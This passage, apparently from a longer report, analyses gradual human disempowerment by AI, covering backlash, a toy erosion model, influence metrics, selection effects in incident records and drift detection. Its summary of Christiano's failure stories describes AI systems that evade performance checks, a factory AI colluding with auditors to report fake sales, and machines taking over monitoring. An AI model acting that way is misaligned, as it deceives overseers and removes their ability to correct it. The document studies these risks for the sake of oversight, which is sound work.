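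### Whether warning events prompt action

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an event alarming enough to make governments act while they still can. *Preparing for a warning shot* argued that a demonstrated failure persuades many more people than a forecast does. Thomas Birkland's research in *After Disaster* (1997) partly supports this. He found that sudden disasters push a problem up the political agenda, but that policy changes much more readily if organised groups already have proposals to promote.

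People can also draw the wrong lesson from an event, or one that is too narrow. In response to the deaths of 1924, companies handled the lead additive more safely but continued to sell it. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet most governments have done little to improve ventilation in public buildings, even though better ventilation would help against the next pandemic. If criminals used AI to cut off a city's water, the city might sensibly buy more AI to defend itself, but this would also increase its dependence on AI.

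An event is likely to lead to restraint only if people blame AI for it, want less AI, and have a workable policy available. Gradual disempowerment is unlikely to meet the first two conditions, because the most obvious remedy for an institution that struggles with complexity is a better AI system. Monitoring could help people identify AI as the cause and develop a workable policy. If a national survey of blood lead had existed in 1924, the Surgeon General's committee could have compared city dwellers' levels from year to year instead of guessing about long-term effects.

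### Conflict and backlash

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh underestimate how much people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that both use only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and leave out feedback that would slow the process. The societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers unlike almost any earlier period of rapid technological change.

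He describes several ways opposition could arise. People respond to what they believe AI is doing to them, so a widespread belief that it causes layoffs could start a political movement even if the layoffs had other causes. Workers who lose out could organise, as the Luddites did in 1811 and 1812, when English textile workers broke power looms. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom. Countries would react differently, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

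Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity", a break in social life that happens because people expect very advanced AI, and that may come before the technology arrives. People could then respond to a sufficiently alarming prediction with resistance that stops it from coming true.

Jedlička identifies a real gap, though Kulveit and his co-authors do discuss resistance. They argue that strikes, protest and revolution currently restrain institutions but would lose their force. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and that governments that suppress a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since we know of the societies that corrected themselves in time partly because they lasted.

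People may also mobilise on AI's side. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs or relationships depend on AI. The users who made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 were an early example.

### Whether gradual change leaves time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, makes the optimistic case that people would have years to study gradual disempowerment as it developed, with capable AI to help them. If an AI system or a small group of people tried to seize power instead, the danger might become obvious only when it was too late, and a powerful opponent would be resisting any response. The notes conclude that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

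The notes also express doubt that everyone would lose influence. Even if nobody earned wages, people would own the companies and the AI systems, so the income would go to them or to a government that could tax it. A few owners might end up with most of the power, but they would still be human. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control. The notes therefore put the likelihood that AI does what its operators want and all humans still lose power at about a tenth of that of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They add that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, given how selfish and incompetent people often are.

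Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership and taxes protect people only while the state enforces them, so a world without wages would rely more heavily on the state. He also doubted that people with formal power would keep real control, noting that Britain still collects taxes in the King's name but the King has little say over them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded. On that view, the monarchy's decline supports Jedlička's expectation of open conflict better than it supports a slow, unnoticed loss of power.

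The notes then try to construct the best version of the scenario and describe it as more convincing than expected. In this version, people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies gradually stop offering AI that tells the truth on those subjects. Optimizing for engagement would then eliminate the truthful advisers on whom the optimistic argument relies.

Social media suggests that time alone is not enough. Researchers have had more than a decade to study ranked feeds and still disagree about the harm, partly because the companies held most of the data. AI might speed up the research, but it would not make companies share their data, and it would also speed up whatever people were trying to study.

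### Whether the means of correction would weaken

Kulveit and colleagues answer the argument from correction by claiming that disempowerment would damage the means of correction. Strikes work because firms need workers, and an official's refusal to follow orders matters because governments need officials. If AI replaces workers and officials, people could see exactly what was happening and still be unable to change it.

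This claim and Jedlička's can be combined in a simple model. Let *h* be people's influence as a share of what they have today, and suppose that AI erodes it by a fixed amount *d* each year. People resist more as they lose more, but they achieve less when they have little influence left, so let their yearly correction be *kh*(1 − *h*), where *k* measures how effective they are. Then influence changes at the rate

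*kh*(1 − *h*) − *d*.

The correction is largest when *h* is one half, where it equals *k*/4. If *k* is 0.4, the largest correction is 0.1 a year. If *d* is 0.05, influence falls to about 85% of today's level and stays there, because resistance then balances the erosion. Jedlička would be right about that society. If *d* is 0.12, even the largest correction is too small, and influence falls to zero. Slowing AI to bring *d* back down to 0.05 would rescue people only if they still had more than about 15% of their influence, because below that level they could no longer correct even the slower erosion.

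These numbers are invented, and real influence is not a single quantity. But the model shows that backlash and collapse can both happen. In the model, the outcome depends on how fast AI erodes influence compared with how well people can respond, and nobody has measured either.

We can at least ask which of the mechanisms work today and whether they depend on people being needed. Strikes still work. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and the studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. The studios agreed because they could not replace the writers, so the case fits Kulveit's theory as well as Jedlička's.

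Courts depend less on anyone's labour. A teenager with no job can sue Meta, as several have. Elections are similar. Retired people produce little, but governments find it very hard to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. They are a good counterexample to the idea that states look after only those who work. Kulveit could reply that today's workers support pensions because they expect to draw them, and that pensioners have never been most of the population in an economy that needed no workers.

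Leaks are more vulnerable because they depend on insiders. Haugen could copy Facebook's research because she worked there, and the New York Times could reconstruct OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o because people who had worked on the model talked to reporters. If AI systems did that work, fewer people would know enough to object, unless developers built systems that reported misconduct to outsiders. Leaks could therefore become a weaker check on companies well before anyone lost the vote.

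David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in August 2025 that elections might continue while voters lost the ability to get what they voted for. Every party might promise to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries would stop them. He also expects protest to backfire, whereas Jedlička sees mobilisation as a brake. Governments tolerate people blocking roads partly because most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks the state would have to restrict protest to survive.

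Kulveit's comparison with oil states offers a rough test of his argument. Many of these states are autocracies, as we would expect if he is right. Norway is not, probably because it was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. One country isn't enough to prove the point, but Norway's history fits Duvenaud's advice to improve institutions before people lose their economic importance. Today's working mechanisms are therefore good evidence that people can still act, but not that they could do so after the change Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

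### Measuring human influence

If correction becomes harder as people lose influence, they need to detect the loss early. Kulveit and his co-authors propose measures for each of the three systems they discuss. Statisticians already collect some of these for other reasons.

| System | Proposed measure | Does anyone collect it? | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Yes, national statistics offices | Governments, through taxes and income support |
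| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI makes | No regular series across companies | Company boards and regulators |
| Economy | Money that AI systems spend without supervision | No public series | Banks and financial regulators |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI makes | A few platforms | Platforms, through labels and ranking |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Surveys and some developers | Developers and health authorities |
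| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Occasional research | Legislatures |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | Partial government inventories | Legislatures, courts and public auditors |
| Politics | Whether votes and other democratic means still change outcomes | Occasional research | Voters and legislatures |

Measures of AI's influence can give very different results depending on what they count. The music service Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks rose from 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025 to 34% in November, but made up only about 0.5% of what people played. Kulveit and his co-authors ask about widely consumed content, so plays are closer than uploads to what they want to measure.

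Government inventories of AI have a similar weakness. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024, over twice as many as the year before. But a system that sorts mail and one that recommends whom to investigate each count as one use, so we can't tell from the total how many decisions officials have stopped making.

The last measure in the table comes closest to influence itself, and political scientists had a version of it before chatbots existed. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 survey questions about US policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the government did in the following years. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups, they concluded in 2014 that ordinary citizens had almost no independent influence. Other researchers pointed out that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that when they disagreed,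 the middle class got its way nearly half the time.

So experts can look at the same data and disagree about whether ordinary people had any influence even before AI. Repeating the study every few years with the same method, using the old results as a fixed baseline, would avoid part of that dispute, because a fall in measured influence would be informative even if nobody agreed on the starting level. It would still be hard to separate AI's effect from those of money or party politics, and researchers would have to wait about four years to learn whether each policy had gone through.

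Somebody would also need the power to act on the results. When the blood survey showed what leaded petrol was doing, the EPA already had authority over fuel additives under a 1970 law, so it could bind every refiner in the country. A company that returned decisions to humans because of a worrying number would put itself at a disadvantage to competitors that did not. A national regulator could remove that disadvantage within its own country, but not between countries. No government has yet given an agency the job of limiting how much of an economy's decision-making AI takes over, and it is not obvious what limit such an agency should set.

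## How much the record should change anyone's mind

Nobody has measured whether societies correct slow changes in AI as reliably as they correct sudden failures, so people argue from the cases they know about. Most of those are widely publicized failures that a company fixed. How much these cases should change someone's mind depends on how they became known and how likely companies would have been to fix them even if slow drift usually went uncorrected.

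### Eddington's fishing net

In a 1939 passage reproduced on the mathematics history site MacTutor, the physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life by casting a net. From his catch, the scientist concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. When an onlooker objects that the sea contains plenty of smaller creatures that the net can't catch, the scientist answers, "what my net can't catch isn't fish".

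The onlooker objects only to the conclusion about length, but the conclusion about gills is wrong too. Copepods, crustaceans often only a millimetre or two long, have no gills because an animal that small can absorb enough oxygen through its body surface. The same small size lets them slip through the net, so the scientist would learn nothing about them by catching more large fish.

If the legibility-gap reply is right, publicity has the same role that size has here, because it both puts a chatbot failure on the list of known cases and pushes the company to fix it.

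The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed cases like the net in a 2009 paper, using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose one hypothesis is that all the fish in a lake are more than ten inches long, and the other is that only half are. You catch ten fish, all of them long. If the net catches fish of every size, this result is certain under the first hypothesis and has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the second, so the ratio is 1,024. If the net lets short fish escape but would fill up under both hypotheses, as Sober assumes, the result is certain either way. The ratio is then 1, and the catch doesn't favour either hypothesis.

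How much a list of corrected AI failures should change anyone's mind depends on how someone compiled it. If they looked only for corrected failures, they would find some in almost any society, so the fact that every case ended in a correction would mean nothing. If they looked for famous failures and then checked what each company did, the corrections are evidence about famous failures. A failure that a company refuses to fix probably stays in the news longer, so this method may even make companies look worse than they are.

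Philosophers have argued over a related point. Sober claimed that a selection effect makes one kind of evidence for design in the universe worthless. Jonathan Weisberg replied in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that the same reasoning would rule out plainly correct inferences in everyday cases, and that Sober was confused about which information to treat as already given. In the chatbot cases, we can reasonably take as given that a failure became public. That fact then can't show how often failures become public, but what the company did next is still informative.

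Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* distinguishes selection effects caused by an instrument, such as a net or a postal survey, from those that arise because someone has to exist to observe anything. The second kind would matter for human extinction, because no one would be left to look back on it. It matters less for gradual disempowerment, since people who had lost their influence could still be around to discuss it.

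Incident databases have the bias towards newsworthy cases that Hoffmann described. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose to US investors, adds that these databases contain too many cases about large, English-speaking developers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, but no entry contains a child's own account. The entries came from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms, who would have had no reason to report on a child who was content with a chatbot.

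### A slow failure that begins with successful repairs

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a slow failure in which people fix problems for some time. He began by arguing that AI makes it much easier to pursue goals people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test thousands of messages to learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use trial and error to learn whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants.

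Christiano expected that people would give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they care about, such as reported crime in place of safety. When a substitute led to manipulation or abuse, people would notice, improve it and add restrictions. He expected this to work for a while. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to find the faults by reasoning, and any large-scale reform would have to overcome millions of systems pursuing their own simple goals. People would be getting richer for part of this time, and he thought there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

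In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan asked Christiano why anyone would keep applying fixes that left the underlying danger in place. Christiano compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fools the boss for a week, the boss can start judging the work over a month, and the employee then avoids any trick that would be discovered within the month. Extending the period handles every problem seen so far. The remaining problems take longer to show than anyone has yet waited, so there is never a past failure to point to. He also thought it would be hard to tell which fixes were "band-aids" and which solved something deeper.

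He wrote a fuller version that year, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In it, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. People solve both problems fairly easily by penalising any system whose results later turn out to be fraudulent. They add more cameras, more audits and audits of the auditors. Over time they stop understanding the factories, the investments or the monitoring, and they judge all of it by whether anything looks wrong. Eventually the machines take over the monitoring, and people never receive a report of trouble.

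Christiano wrote that this scenario assumed a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected. Unlike gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and his co-authors define it, his scenarios also depend on AI systems that are not really trying to do what people want. But the early repairs don't depend on that difference, because a society that would eventually lose influence through perfectly obedient AI would also have good reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting people.

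Christiano published his account in 2019, four years before Bing's chatbot misbehaved, so he can't have fitted it to the record. Rohin Shah, who gave a more hopeful argument the same year, also expected developers to learn from early failures. Since they disagreed only about what would come later, companies' early repairs do little to show which of them is right.

### A worked example with three hypotheses

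Bayes' theorem shows how much a record like this should change someone's beliefs. The person multiplies the probability they gave each hypothesis beforehand (its *prior*) by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The example uses three hypotheses about the society we live in.

- C: it corrects loud failures and slow drift.
- G: it corrects loud failures but not slow drift.
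- N: it doesn't reliably correct even loud failures.

Companies changed or withdrew their systems after most of the well-known failures. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the record | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: corrects both | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.69 |
| G: corrects only loud failures | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.170 | 0.26 |
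| N: doesn't reliably correct either | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.05 |

The record is nearly as probable under G as under C, for the reason Christiano's account suggests. It is much less probable under N, though still possible, since companies might have been lucky or unusually worried about their reputations in these few years.

The total probability that slow drift goes uncorrected falls from 0.50 to 0.31. Slow drift goes uncorrected under both G and N, and the large drop in the probability of N outweighs the rise in G from 0.20 to 0.26. Someone who worries about gradual disempowerment might take the rise in G alone as support.

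The strong reading of the legibility-gap reply, that the record is no evidence at all, fails on these numbers. If it were right, the record would be equally probable whether or not society corrects slow drift, and the total would have stayed at 0.50. But the record's probability is 0.90 if society corrects slow drift and 0.40 if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The 0.40 is an average over G and N, weighted by their priors: (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10) / 0.50. The weak reading still stands, because nearly all of the change comes from ruling out N. The likelihood ratio between C and G is only about 1.06.

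This also limits what further incidents could add. Suppose companies correct another hundred loud failures, and each correction is equally probable under C and G. Those corrections could rule out N, but they couldn't lower the probability of uncorrected drift below about 27%. Lowering it further would take cases that are more probable under C than under G, such as a gradual and profitable change that someone corrected without an incident.

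### What happens with other numbers

A reader who starts with different beliefs should end up somewhere else, so it's worth changing the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that drift goes uncorrected, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% |
| N starts at 5% and G at 45% | 50% | 46% |
| N starts at 0%, with C and G in the same proportion as before | 29% | 27% |
| The record has a probability of 0.5 under N | 50% | 42% |
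| The record has a probability of 0.45 under G | 50% | 21% |

The prior for N best explains why people disagree. Anyone who was already sure that companies would fix embarrassing failures, and worried only about slow drift, should hardly change their mind when companies do fix them. Kulveit and his co-authors seem close to this position, since they accept that existing institutions correct many problems today. Someone who feared that AI companies would ignore even public disasters has learned a good deal from the record. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same record and still disagree about whether it was reassuring.

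The probability of the record under N depends on what counts as a correction. If any response to a scandal counts, even a society that was bad at fixing AI might produce a long list of corrections. xAI, for example, could delete a few lines from a prompt in minutes. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction from superhuman AI, argues that developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare and never find out exactly what went wrong, and notes that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025. The argument is somewhat too strong, since OpenAI did trace part of the April problem to a particular reward signal and later reduced flattery in its default model. But Grok failed again soon after xAI had repaired it, so a probability well above 0.10 is defensible.

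If we counted only corrections that last, a record in which every failure was corrected would be stronger evidence. But under that stricter definition, some failures in the actual record no longer count as corrected, so the calculation can't treat them all as corrected.

The last row of the table favors the optimist. It applies to someone who counts the quieter corrections, such as the reduction in ChatGPT's teasers or the rollback of o4-mini, and thinks a society that corrected only loud failures would have been half as likely to make them. That person must also count the slow changes that companies left alone, such as the flattery that stayed in GPT-4o after April 2025 and Grok's softer answers about Musk and Trump, which are more probable under G than under C. There are so few cases of either kind that a reasonable person could put the overall ratio above or below 1.

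### What silence is worth

Optimists sometimes also argue that if AI were slowly doing serious damage, we would surely have heard about it. This argument is about whether harmful drift is happening at all, whereas C, G and N are about whether society would correct it.

Let *q* be the probability that harmful drift, if it were under way, would have caused a recognised incident by now. Assume that no such incident occurs if there is no drift. Seeing none then multiplies the odds of drift (the probability that it is happening divided by the probability that it isn't) by 1 − *q*. If the probability of drift was 50% beforehand, it falls to 47% when *q* is 0.1 and to 17% when *q* is 0.8.

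Sober's main example works the same way. If two species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, intermediate animals must have existed. Failing to find a fossil of one is evidence against common ancestry, but the evidence is very weak if such animals rarely left fossils. "Absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is therefore an exaggeration. The absence counts for something whenever *q* is above zero, and how much it counts depends on *q*.

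Families have sued over deaths that they blame on chatbots' flattery and users' dependence, so those problems have not gone unreported. The argument applies mainly to quiet delegation, where researchers have so far found less checking but no clear harm.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that a harm reaches a public database only if someone can detect it, recognise it as an AI failure, and report it. If each of these three steps lets through 93% of the cases that reach it, *q* is about 0.8, but if each lets through 46%, *q* is about 0.1. Losing just over half the cases at each step is therefore enough to make an absence of reports almost worthless as evidence.

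As an example of a case likely to be missed, the paper describes a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody affected can afford to pursue it, and no journalist writes about it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, so the slow harm ends by accident, without anyone having identified the pattern.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists features an event needs to prompt a response, three of which bear on *q*. The event has to come early enough for people to act, make an impression, and happen quickly enough that people experience it as a moment. The first requirement affects what *q* can be used for. Drift might have an 80% chance of causing an incident eventually but only a 10% chance of causing one in the first five years. The 10% figure is the right one for judging what the lack of an incident so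 far shows. The chance of a timely warning also depends on how much of the remaining 70 points would come before it was too late.

Good repairs can also lower *q*, as when crisis detection prevents the severe cases that would have raised the alarm. Christiano warned in 2019 that, more generally, a society that dealt well with small failures might never see a medium-sized one. An optimist who cites both the successful repairs and the absence of disasters may therefore be counting the same evidence twice. If repairs have cut *q* from 0.8 to 0.1, the absence of disasters multiplies the odds of drift by 0.9 instead of 0.2.

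Matthew Brewer disputes the view that missing evidence matters only in proportion to *q*. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, he argues that scientists who study the distant past use missing evidence productively even when they had little chance of finding any, because its absence gives them a reason to investigate the assumptions connected with their hypothesis. This doesn't change the arithmetic, but it is sensible advice when *q* is low or unknown. For instance, a company could add artificial conversations that show slowly growing dependence to a copy of its logs and check whether its monitoring staff find them. If the staff miss most of these, their failure to find real cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

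### Whether a developer could detect small steps

Slow drift happens in small steps, but their size rarely prevents a company with hundreds of millions of users from detecting it.

Suppose that with each release of a chatbot, people become slightly more likely to consult it before making a decision, and their average score on a measure of this tendency rises by 0.05 standard deviations. That moves the typical user from the 50th to the 52nd percentile of the original distribution. The company runs an A/B test with *n* users on the old version and *n* on the new one. Chance alone makes the two averages differ by roughly √(2/*n*) standard deviations. In a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the company reports a change only if the averages differ by at least 1.96√(2/*n*) standard deviations.

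With 1,000 users on each version, the chance variation is about 0.045, so the measured difference has to reach 0.088 to stand out from chance. A real rise of 0.05 would produce a difference that large only about 20% of the time. With about 6,300 users on each version, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. With 100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.009 and the company is almost certain to detect it.

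| Users on each version | Smallest difference reported | Chance of finding a rise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 20% |
| 6,300 | 0.035 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | almost 100% |

Outsiders are much closer to the top row. MIT's trial with OpenAI ended with 981 people, divided among several conditions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to a similar imbalance in incident reporting, because developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems and public databases can't. Independent researchers might need years to establish a drift that a developer could find in an afternoon, or might never establish it. The value of *q* for the public therefore depends heavily on what developers choose to publish.

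Large developers have big enough samples, but they may be measuring the wrong thing, comparing it with the wrong baseline, or counting a harmful rise as a success.

Tests detect only what they are designed to measure. OpenAI had more than enough users in April 2025 to detect extra flattery, but none of its launch tests measured it. Flattery is fairly easy to measure, because a company can give each model the same prompts and score the answers. Dependence is harder to measure, because it involves how people behave over months, partly away from the chatbot. A two-week A/B test would miss an effect that takes six months to appear, however many people took part.

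### Choosing a frozen baseline

Detecting a rise doesn't mean anyone will act on it. A product manager who learns that a release raised reliance by 0.05 standard deviations could reasonably decide that such a small change doesn't justify delaying a better model, and decide the same about each later release. If every release added that much, then after 20 releases average reliance would have risen by a full standard deviation, and the typical user would be as reliant as a user at the 84th percentile was at the start.

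Comparing each new version with the original, as a frozen baseline, shows the accumulated rise and needs far fewer users than comparing it with its predecessor. After four releases the total rise is 0.2 standard deviations, which a comparison with the original would detect about 99% of the time with 1,000 users on each version. If each version were compared only with its predecessor, also with 1,000 users on each, all four comparisons would miss the rise about 41% of the time. Even if one detected a change, it would look like a single small one.

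A company can keep such a baseline in two practical ways. It can store an old model and run it on a fixed set of prompts alongside each new one, which is cheap and shows how the chatbot's behaviour has changed. Or it can keep a small random group of users on the old version for a year and compare them with everyone else to see how people have changed. The second method is better for measuring dependence, but it denies those users a year of improvements, including safety fixes, and many of them would probably leave. The company could reduce both problems by holding back only the features it suspects of causing dependence, such as memory or follow-up questions, and updating everything else.

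The date of the baseline matters too. If OpenAI had used the late March 2025 version of GPT-4o as a fixed baseline, later tests would have treated the flattery already in that version as normal. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a similar problem for society as a whole, which is whether people whose "epistemic floor" (roughly, their basic ability to judge what is true) has already dropped could still recognise that institutions had stopped serving them. If the damage began with social media, even a baseline from before ChatGPT would include some of it. That is a good reason not to assume any baseline is healthy, but a baseline is still useful because a measurement from 2026 would let us detect further decline by 2030, even if things were already bad.

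An old measure can also stop fitting what people do, as Dai and colleagues found with their early features for Reddit posts. One remedy is to add new measures regularly while continuing the old ones, so that each new series overlaps with an earlier one long enough to compare them. Statistical offices do much the same with consumer prices, because what people buy changes over time.

### Whether a rise counts as good

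The remaining obstacle is judgment. OpenAI treated the higher return rate in its April A/B test as evidence in favour of the flattering update, and a larger test would only have made the company more confident.

Many signs of slow drift share this ambiguity, including the falling rate at which Anthropic's staff correct Claude. A chatbot that a teenager talks to every evening may be helping with homework or replacing friends. A company can't resolve the ambiguity by deciding in advance that every rise is bad, because it would then reject most real improvements.

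A developer that wants to know whether rising use is good for people can decide in advance which second measurement would settle the question. In Bastani and colleagues' trial with Turkish students, the unaided exam showed a harm that the practice scores had not. The developer could similarly test a random sample of users on tasks they used to manage alone. It would also have to say beforehand how large a fall in performance would make it change the product, because by the time the results came in, it would already be earning revenue from the increased use.
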